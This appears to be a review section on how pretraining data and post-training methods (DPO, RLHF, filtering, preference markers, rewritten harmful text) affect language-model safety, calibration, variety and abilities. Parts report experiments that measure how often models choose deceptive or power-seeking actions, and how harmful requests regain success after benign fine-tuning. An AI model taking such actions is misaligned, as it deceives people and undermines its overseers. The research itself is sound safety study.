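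The effect of telling a model that it is an AI assistant supports the idea that the models had learned something about AIs in particular. When told only this, the tuned unfiltered model made misaligned choices more often, rising from 35% to 41% on the main questions and from 29% to 39% on the held-out ones. The filtered model's rates rose by about a percentage point or less. The same instruction lowered the rates of Llama-2 7B and OLMo-2 7B, so other training can evidently lead a model to associate "AI assistant" with better behavior.

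### Replies and the missing reinforcement learning

The experiment used DPO but no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what would survive RLHF. It also didn't include the long training on checkable problems that recent reasoning models receive. A choice between two letters is weak evidence of what a model would do over a long task with real tools, and models of this size can't manage such tasks.

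Later work has given mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes one study in which training a model on documents about its constitution (a statement of its intended values) improved its behaviour in new tests where it acted as an agent, and the improvement could persist through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning training, and there was no clear benefit in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. A third found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. These studies varied midtraining, so they are more direct evidence about the late additions than about 500 billion tokens of altered pretraining.

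A full replication by the original team looks unlikely, since the laboratory that ran the experiment says in its post *announcing geodesic research* that it is moving away from full pretraining runs. The laboratory also says that *Teaching Claude Why*, which touches on preparing a model for reinforcement learning in this way, gives too little detail for others to repeat the work.

### Applying preferences during pretraining

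Developers can also leave bad conduct in the text and mark it as bad. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with models of 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that broke a style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each one according to its score. The models learned to predict both kinds of text. After training, the researchers gave them the "good" marker first to get good text.

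The average toxicity score of the models' writing fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with the markers, which let the model learn from all of the text without imitating all of it. Discarding low-scoring documents also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did.

The researchers then tested introducing preferences late. They took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of pretraining and used the markers only for the remaining tokens. On personal information, these models scored 0.0018 and 0.0023, while the model trained with markers throughout scored better, at 0.0013. Starting early also helped against hostile prompts. It took ten rounds of attacks to bring a model trained with markers throughout to the score that a late-trained model reached after one. Neither kind of model was safe, since the attacks were still becoming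 more effective after ten rounds.

This is evidence for starting early, but it isn't a comparison with RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. A better-tuned version or a larger model might have done better. The researchers also used the same automatic scorers to label the training text and evaluate the results, so the models may have learned some of the scorers' mistakes.

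### Rewriting harmful text

A marker labels a passage as bad without explaining why. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages, keeping the facts and adding the missing context. One page that offered a historical postcard of a lynching with little comment became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The researchers turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into moral lessons written like educational web pages. They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text.

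The researchers trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave them all similar instruction tuning with safety examples but no preference training. Just after tuning, almost no harmful requests succeeded against any of the models. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tried the harmful requests again.

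| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | 8.4% |

The last result also depends on a different way of generating answers. At each step, the program compares several continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the warning tag, and chooses among the rest. Changing the text alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Teaching the tag only during instruction tuning left the rate at about 30%, so the tag needed to be in the pretraining text.

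A test of the models just after safety tuning would have missed all these differences. Similar scores after post-training don't prove that it has erased the effects of pretraining, because further training can bring the differences back.

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the models slightly easier to misuse, which Maini and colleagues suggest is because those models had never learned to recognise harmful material. The same group found a similar effect in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained some models on safe text alone at first, then added the rewritten pages and refusals after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, these were the safest base models, while the model that had only safe text throughout was the least safe. With the method that avoids the warning tag, adding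 the material from the start worked best. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the best results with ordinary sampling came from adding it at the start or after 20%. The best timing therefore depends on how developers will train and use the model later.

### Why toxic text can help when filtering also helps

The 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues is the most direct test of preference training on models that have seen different amounts of bad conduct. They trained their models with SFT on general instruction data and DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. On prompts about minority groups, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100, the untuned models scored 41.4 without 4chan text and 49.5 with 10%. After DPO, the order reversed, and the model without 4chan text scored 38.9 while the one with 10% scored 27.5. Beyond 15%, toxicity after DPO began to rise again. SFT alone showed the same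 pattern, but with differences of less than two points.

This seems to conflict with Tice and colleagues' finding that removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, but both can be true. Text about a behaviour can make a model more inclined to behave that way and also better at representing the behaviour internally. Post-training can reduce the inclination if it targets the behaviour, and a clear internal representation may make this easier. Otherwise, the inclination largely remains. The preferences in the 4chan experiment evidently discouraged toxic language, whereas Tice and colleagues' safety examples had little to do with deception or the pursuit of power.

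This explanation fits the main results, but nobody has tested it directly. A test would train models with and without accounts of AI deception, then give some models of each kind post-training aimed at deception and the rest post-training aimed at something else. It would also need to vary when the accounts appear in training, since timing mattered so much in Tice and colleagues' experiment.

Developers can keep information about bad conduct in the training text while identifying it as bad, as the markers, the rewritten pages and the documents about aligned AIs all did. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering made little difference once the aligned documents were present. With the system prompt, tuned models chose the misaligned action 7% of the time with filtering and 9% without. The case for filtering is stronger when developers want a model not to know about a subject. Tice and colleagues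 cite earlier work in which removing documents left models without knowledge of particular technical subjects, and they suggest also removing detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning.

### Political leanings from news and Reddit

Text can change a model's attitudes without being toxic or describing AI. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older models, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on six collections of text of similar size. RoBERTa fills in blanks and does not write whole answers. The collections were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites, and the same three categories from Reddit. A classifier had first removed posts likely to be hateful.

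The researchers measured attitudes with the political compass test, which converts responses to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. For RoBERTa, they compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" in a blank after each statement. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest reported change came from left-leaning Reddit forums, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller, with Reddit text moving RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes.

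The effects carried over into supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa on the same examples to detect hate speech. On hate speech against Black people, the version previously trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored 88.0, compared with 89.8 for the version previously trained on left-leaning Reddit text. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored 86.9 and the left-leaning version 85.1. A leaning acquired from ordinary news and discussion can therefore slightly change how a model judges other text, even when its later training contains nothing partisan.

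Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the compass test has vague statements, an unclear scoring system and a focus on Western politics. The probability a model assigns to one word in a blank is also weak evidence of what a modern assistant would say in conversation. The models had no preference training, and such training might remove a political leaning or replace it with the labellers' own.

### Whether models revert to their pretraining

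If later training only covers up what a model learned first, a little more training might uncover it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression. A good predictor can encode text in fewer bits, so a model's loss on a dataset measures how well it compresses that dataset. Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on a large dataset, standing for pretraining, and a small one, standing for alignment. When they add a little of a third dataset, their theory predicts

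size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same value for both datasets

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull. If the pretraining text is a thousand times the size of the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment set should deteriorate about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. But the theorem treats the model as learning from all three datasets together and assumes a particular statistical distribution for each. Developers train in stages, so the order and size of the updates also matter.

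The first experiment tested whether it is easier to move a model back to an earlier stage of training than forward to a later one. The researchers saved three copies of a model during SFT and had each answer new prompts. To move models forward, they trained earlier copies on later copies' answers, and to move them back, they did the reverse. Moving back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.159 against 0.202, but others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Earlier copies' answers may also be more predictable, which would lower the loss even without any pull towards pretraining.

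In the second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. After the initial drop, the decline slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model approaching its pretrained behaviour. They report that this rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. However, the second round directly taught the opposite behaviour, so a fall in the score doesn't by itself show a return to pretrained behaviour. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers did not track elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

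Tice and colleagues tested whether harmless further training would make their post-trained models revert to their earlier behaviour. They fine-tuned the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where post-training had left them. A LessWrong post about the same project, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports the opposite, that harmless fine-tuning moved the models back towards their rates after midtraining. The paper describes its test in more detail, but because the two accounts disagree, this is weak evidence either way.

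Maini and colleagues did see safety deteriorate after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Mathematics examples train a model to answer every request, which works directly against refusing harmful ones. There is no particular reason to expect multiple-choice questions and Python exercises to change which action a model picks in a dilemma.

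## Comparisons of the same model before and after tuning

Researchers can give a base model and its tuned version the same task and measure what differs. This takes less compute than pretraining models on altered text, and it often requires no training at all because many developers release both versions. The comparison shows what post-training changed, but not which pretraining text supplied the parts that stayed the same, because both versions learned from all of it.

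Some of the measured difference between a base model and its tuned version may come from the prompt format. People normally prompt a tuned model through a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers around each speaker's turn, but give a base model plain text to continue.

### The claim that tuning teaches format and style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small number of good examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

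To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no preference training. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or mentioned other answers, so that the rest read like an assistant's answers. Most of the examples were therefore the kind of web text that base models already learn from.

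Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Claude's 46%, Bard's 58% and DaVinci003's 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. OpenAI trained DaVinci003 with RLHF, but from a different base model, so LIMA's result against it is weak evidence about RLHF. The fairest comparison was with a copy of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. People tended to prefer LIMA, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their number.

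LIMA was weaker at refusing harmful requests. Its training set had only 13 harmful or offensive requests, and it responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious test prompts.

### How often tuning changes the next token

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta had trained with SFT and RLHF, with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. The base model ranked it first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%.

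The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". The two models usually agreed on the words that carried the facts. They differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. Results were similar for two models that had been tuned only with SFT.

These percentages make the models look more alike than they are in use. The base model always predicted the next token from the tuned model's preceding words, and an opening like "Thank you for asking! The" already indicates what sort of document to continue. In a 100-token answer, the base model's top-ranked token would have differed at about 22 positions, and the first difference could have led to a different answer. A single token such as "cannot" may also turn an answer into a refusal. Because the comparison uses rankings rather than probabilities,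 a position counts as unchanged even if the base model gives the top-ranked word a probability of 40% and the tuned model gives it 99%.

Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without tuning, by putting a general instruction and three example conversations in the style of a polite assistant before each request. On their 1,000 test instructions, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-2-70B did as well as the tuned versions or better. Earlier work had found only that a good prompt narrowed InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3.

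Exam results also fit the hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an average exam score of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF. But RLHF greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model chooses the truth over common misconceptions. The base model evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but tended to repeat popular sayings, as expected of a model trained to match what people write. An early Interconnects blog post, *How RLHF actually works*, similarly describes RLHF as a form of style transfer that filters topics and removes odd outputs but doesn't teach a model new subjects or how to code.

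### Objections from tasks with right answers

Human judges of chat answers may reward style and miss errors. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test questions, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy got 46.5% right. But GPT-4o, judging the same answers with LIMA's comparison prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

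The researchers also varied the number of examples. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept decreasing as the number grew into the thousands. Accuracy followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in examples multiplied accuracy by roughly the same factor. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

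In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply that the dispute arises because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "superficial". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that, with access to the model's parameters, reaches a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the parameters. In these terms, the hypothesis is that a pretrained model lets very short programs reach high scores on tasks that would otherwise need very long ones.

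The first-stage base models they tested, from before midtraining, solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems unaided. A program of only 545 bytes, the length of a short paragraph, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Base models needed much larger programs to reach their best scores. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its maximum of 67.6%, and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs larger than about one kilobyte hardly improved scores further. No program they tried got the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 above 1.1% when its weights were random.

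Post-training therefore made it easy to reach high scores that pretraining had already made possible. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%, although the data used for it included GSM8K's training problems. These results partly reconcile the two sides, since a few examples can produce a respectable score but a much better one takes many more. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no limit on how long a "short" program may be, which makes their version of the hypothesis hard to refute. They also count only the finished program and leave out the work of finding it.

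Another way to test the hypothesis is to look inside the network. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions, using simple classifiers to find what information their internal activity contained. One task was to say whether statements were true, including ones containing "not". From the internal activity of every model, the classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly. Post-training largely fixed their answers.

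On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written German texts, the models' answers were worse on average after post-training. Here too the classifiers found the information, but the models made little use of it in their answers and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. In the two models for which Laubrock had a copy from each stage, the decline happened during SFT.

These results support the idea that tuning mostly changes how a model uses what it already represents. They give less support to calling the changes "superficial", because the parameter changes responsible for the worse authorship judgments were in the network's early layers, not just near the output, and strongly affected whether answers were right.

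### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure the gap by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, its calibration error is 15 points.

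OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration much worse. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in six recent open models. Without a chat template, tuning raised accuracy on the exam questions of MMLU by 3.7 points on average, but also raised calibration error from 6.2 points to 19.3. Adding the template raised the error to 22.0, so the template accounted for only a small part of the increase.

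The tuned models' stated confidence was also less accurate than the base models', so asking them how sure they were did not solve the problem. When the researchers presented an answer as the model's own, its stated confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, than when they presented the same answer as the user's.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for why base models are calibrated. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time on a certain kind of question but is right only 60% of the time, it could lower its cross-entropy loss by giving that answer less often. Pretraining should therefore correct the mismatch whenever the correction is easy to learn. This applies to the meaning of answers as well as to single tokens. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant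 the same thing, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models of many sizes were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. The theory also predicts this exception, because a model can't predict its final answer before it has done the working.

Preference training and reinforcement learning don't give a model the same reason to stay calibrated that pretraining does. Suppose a model can't tell the questions in a group apart, and its first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30%. A calibrated base model gives the two answers in those proportions. If the model is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a KL penalty of β = 0.2, the first choice earns 0.4 more on average than the second, which multiplies its odds by exp(0.4/0.2), or 7.4. The ideal policy gives the first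 choice 95% of the time, though that answer is still right only 70% of the time.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should do less harm to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that the one trained with SFT and then DPO was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The result covers only one family of models, but it fits the theory. RLHF may worsen miscalibration further, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work showing that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct.

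Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight pairs of models on sorting users' requests into categories. Tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. In one of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error fell from 39.6 points to 32.9. On Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' exam questions, the same pair's error rose from 6.6 to 11.8 without the template. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that tuning worsened many measures on multiple-choice questions but may improve some when the model answers freely. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, so it may overstate the problem for ordinary use.

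### Variety and predictability

Tuning can also make a model more predictable by putting more probability on its most likely answer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight bias towards 7. The tuned models chose 7 far more often. Tuning seems to have magnified a human preference for 7 that the model had already learned from its training text.

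The models were also asked for ten random numbers in a row. The base model's sequences usually contained about three repeats, as truly random sequences of this kind do. The tuned models most often produced none. People make the same mistake, because repeats don't look random to them.

Being predictable is a disadvantage in games like rock paper scissors. West and Potts had each model play against a program that could see the probabilities of the model's next move and chose the best reply. They also tested a version of hide and seek in which the program searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

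| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own tuning | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

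Base models did best in every column of the results table, though none played randomly. SFT caused some of the decline, and DPO caused more. No real opponent can read a model's probabilities, so the scores exaggerate what a model would lose in practice. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original and the tuned models' poems more pleasant.

Which stage removes the most variety depends on the training recipe. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares several tuned versions of Olmo 3. The version trained to reason at length lost most of its variety during SFT, and the chat version during DPO. A third version skipped both stages and applied reinforcement learning with checkable rewards directly to the base model. It kept about 94% of the base model's variety on a typical task. So reinforcement learning does not always narrow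 a model's answers much, although in the chat version it removed 37% of the base model's variety on GSM8K.

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because varied wrong answers to a math problem are of little use. After SFT, the reasoning version kept only 36% of the base model's variety on GSM8K, but it got 92% of the problems right. The loss matters more for stories, suggestions and contested questions, where several different answers may all be good.

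#### Opinions

In theory, preference training should narrow the range of views a model expresses on contested questions, even if the labellers are perfectly representative. Suppose people split 60 to 40 between two opinions, and the base model expresses them in the same proportions. If 60% of labellers prefer answers with the majority view, the Bradley-Terry model gives those answers a reward about 0.41 higher. With β at 0.2, the ideal policy then expresses the majority view 92% of the time. A developer who wants the model to describe both views has to ensure that labellers reward answers that do so.

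This is a calculation, not a measurement. Some of the evidence from real tuning comes from earlier studies, cited in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026), which found that instruction tuning and RLHF affect the opinions and political leanings models express.

### Where the AI-like style comes from

Anand and colleagues studied prose style by having base models and their tuned versions continue the openings of news articles, college essays, short stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations close in length to the human original and removed nonsensical base-model text. Pangram, the most accurate AI-writing detector they used, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

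The style that people recognise as AI writing therefore comes largely from post-training rather than from learning to predict web text. The base models' continuations also shared more and longer word-for-word passages with a large collection of human writing than the tuned models' continuations did. They still shared fewer than the human originals did.

The chat template explains part of the gap. When the researchers gave three tuned models the same plain-text prompts as their base versions, the tuned models' detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher. The main comparison shows that the change happens somewhere in post-training, but it can't separate the effects of example answers, human preferences and safety rules. Separating them would require training the same base model in several different ways.

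The researchers also traced part of the style to the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity of a tuned model and of its base version, subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, and removed that direction from the tuned model's activity as it generated text. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of the eleven models. The text remained much more relevant than the base models' text, though it was somewhat less fluent than before the removal. In the tuned versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the rate fell by only about 6 points, so a single direction doesn't capture the style in every model.

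### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Researchers disagree most about what before-and-after comparisons show about reasoning. Reinforcement learning with a checker makes models much better at mathematics and programming, but it may do this either by teaching them to solve new problems or by making them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally.

To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, another name for pass@N: the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first to 90% and leaves the second at 2%. The average scores are then:

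| Attempts allowed | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 46% |
| 10 | 58% | 59% |
| 100 | 93% | 93% |

The trained model scores almost three times as high as the untuned model with one attempt per problem, but they score the same with 100 attempts, because training made a solution more frequent without making a new problem solvable. If training had also removed the rare solution to the second problem, the trained model could not score above 50%, however many attempts it had.

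Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. By Qu's account, the models trained with reinforcement learning did substantially better than their base models on a single attempt, but the advantage often disappeared when both had enough attempts. Qu also cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who varied the mixture of pretraining text and found that reinforcement learning tended to amplify patterns the mixture had already established. Varying the mixture made it possible to link the effect to the pretraining text, which comparing one model before and after tuning cannot do.

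Clay and colleagues discuss the finding that random rewards can improve the mathematics scores of Qwen models. In their explanation, a model's most probable answers appear most often in its samples and so collect the most reward by chance. If those answers are already mostly right and all the training prompts are about mathematics, random rewards can make them more probable. Such a gain is very unlikely to come from learning something new.

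However, large values of k can overstate a base model's ability. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 63% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts.

#### Evidence that it can

Several later experiments have found gains that are hard to explain as amplification. Qu describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models individual functions but never showed them how to apply one function to the result of another. The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and the skill transferred to new settings.

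Bansal and colleagues (2026), also cited by Qu, applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, which improved success both on the first attempt and over many attempts. When they first fine-tuned the models on examples, as developers usually do, reinforcement learning mainly concentrated their output on fewer answers. These findings and the Olmo 3 results on variety suggest that some of the narrowing people attribute to reinforcement learning may come from the supervised stage before it.

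Clay and colleagues argue that the base model sets a firm limit only when the reward is all or nothing. Their success with partial credit on one AIME problem is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model could already solve the problem about once in 26 attempts.

The length of training could also matter. A model that starts with a success rate of one in 100,000 will look incapable in any practical pass@k test, and a short training run will probably never produce one of its rare successes. A longer run may produce some, and repeated rounds can then make them common. The lack of a gain at large k after a short run therefore doesn't rule out a gain after a longer one.

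The opposing results are compatible if, as Qu proposes, the outcome depends on whether the base model already produces complete solutions or only the separate steps.

#### How far this carries over to RLHF

All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and pass@k can only be measured on such tasks. It can't be measured for letters of condolence, for example, because they have no correct answer. Scores from a reward model could identify the best of 1,000 letters, but as the number of letters grows, the highest-scoring one is more likely to be one that the reward model has mistakenly overrated.

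The dependence on the base model should carry over to RLHF. A fixed ceiling is less likely to carry over, because a reward model can give partial improvements a higher score. The KL penalty still limits how far the policy can move.

Someone using an assistant normally sees one answer, so they mostly need good answers to be reliable, even if the model gains no new ability. Losing the rare answers matters more to a developer who plans further reinforcement learning.

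## Experiments that change model size and keep the method fixed

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what tuning did at one size. Researchers tune models of several sizes in the same way to find out how large the starting model should be, but the answer depends on what they measure. Suppose tuning raises a small model's test score from 30% to 50% and a large model's from 60% to 70%, and the large model takes ten times as much compute to tune. The large model ends with the higher score, but the small one gains twice as many points, and twenty times as many per unit of compute. Tuning also removes nearly the same share of each model's mistakes, 29% for the small model and 25% for the large one. Published studies have used all of these measures, which explains some of their apparent disagreements.

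### InstructGPT at three sizes

For InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. All three used the same demonstrations, rankings and 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts. Each model wrote 256,000 answers during reinforcement learning.

Policies of every size also shared one reward model with 6 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might predict people's choices better, but Ouyang and colleagues found its training less stable. This made it less suitable as the starting point for PPO's value network, which estimates how much reward the policy can expect and was initialized as a copy of the reward model. Using a reward model and a value network of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed. In early experiments the smaller reward model produced equally strong policies, and using it throughout made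 policies of different sizes easier to compare.

The labellers preferred the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to untuned GPT-3, but this doesn't show that a small tuned model is as good as a large tuned one. The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that an automatic scorer rated both true and informative. The prompt included six example questions with answers.

| Training | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
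|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 19.3 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Demonstrations only | 26.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 57.4 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning mixed with pretraining text | 28.5 | 46.4 | 68.9 |

Model size made little difference before reinforcement learning but a large difference afterwards. In the last row, which shows the version OpenAI called InstructGPT, the largest model scored more than twice as high as the smallest. Mixing in pretraining text also erased most of the smallest model's gain, while the largest model kept most of its gain.

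On some tasks, a small tuned model does worse than a large untuned one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how often models removed offensive words from a sentence when told to. InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time with about 1.3 billion parameters and 35.6% with 175 billion. Untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time.

The labellers' preference probably reflects what OpenAI's customers wanted. More than half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which an untuned model often doesn't attempt. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on tuning was a better investment than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

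### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the abilities a model loses through RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues published scores for each model size, with and without pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning. The table shows the difference in points between each model and GPT-3 of the same size when the prompt contained worked examples.

| Test | RL alone, 1.3B | RL alone, 6B | RL alone, 175B | With pretraining text, 1.3B | With pretraining text, 6B | With pretraining text, 175B |
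|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| French to English | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −3.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +0.9 | +1.7 | +2.9 |

On all five tests, reinforcement learning alone lowered the largest model's performance the most and the middle-sized model's the least. Mixing in pretraining text removed most of the drop at every size. Even without that text, the largest model's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 71.1% on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

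Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found a different pattern in models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before any preference training, they placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each task. On two Python tests, this lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The researchers think the long prompt confused the smaller models.

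The experiments also used context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match the next-token probabilities the original model gives with it. Both the prompt and context distillation slightly lowered scores on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and the drop did not depend much on model size.

Anthropic then applied RLHF to models of the same seven sizes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the small models lost a good deal of average accuracy on seven standard tests. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved when the prompt contained only the question, and stayed level when it also contained worked examples. RLHF may therefore have mainly taught the large models what kind of answer a question calls for, which worked examples also show. Bai and colleagues warn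 that extrapolating from small models alone could mislead researchers about RLHF.

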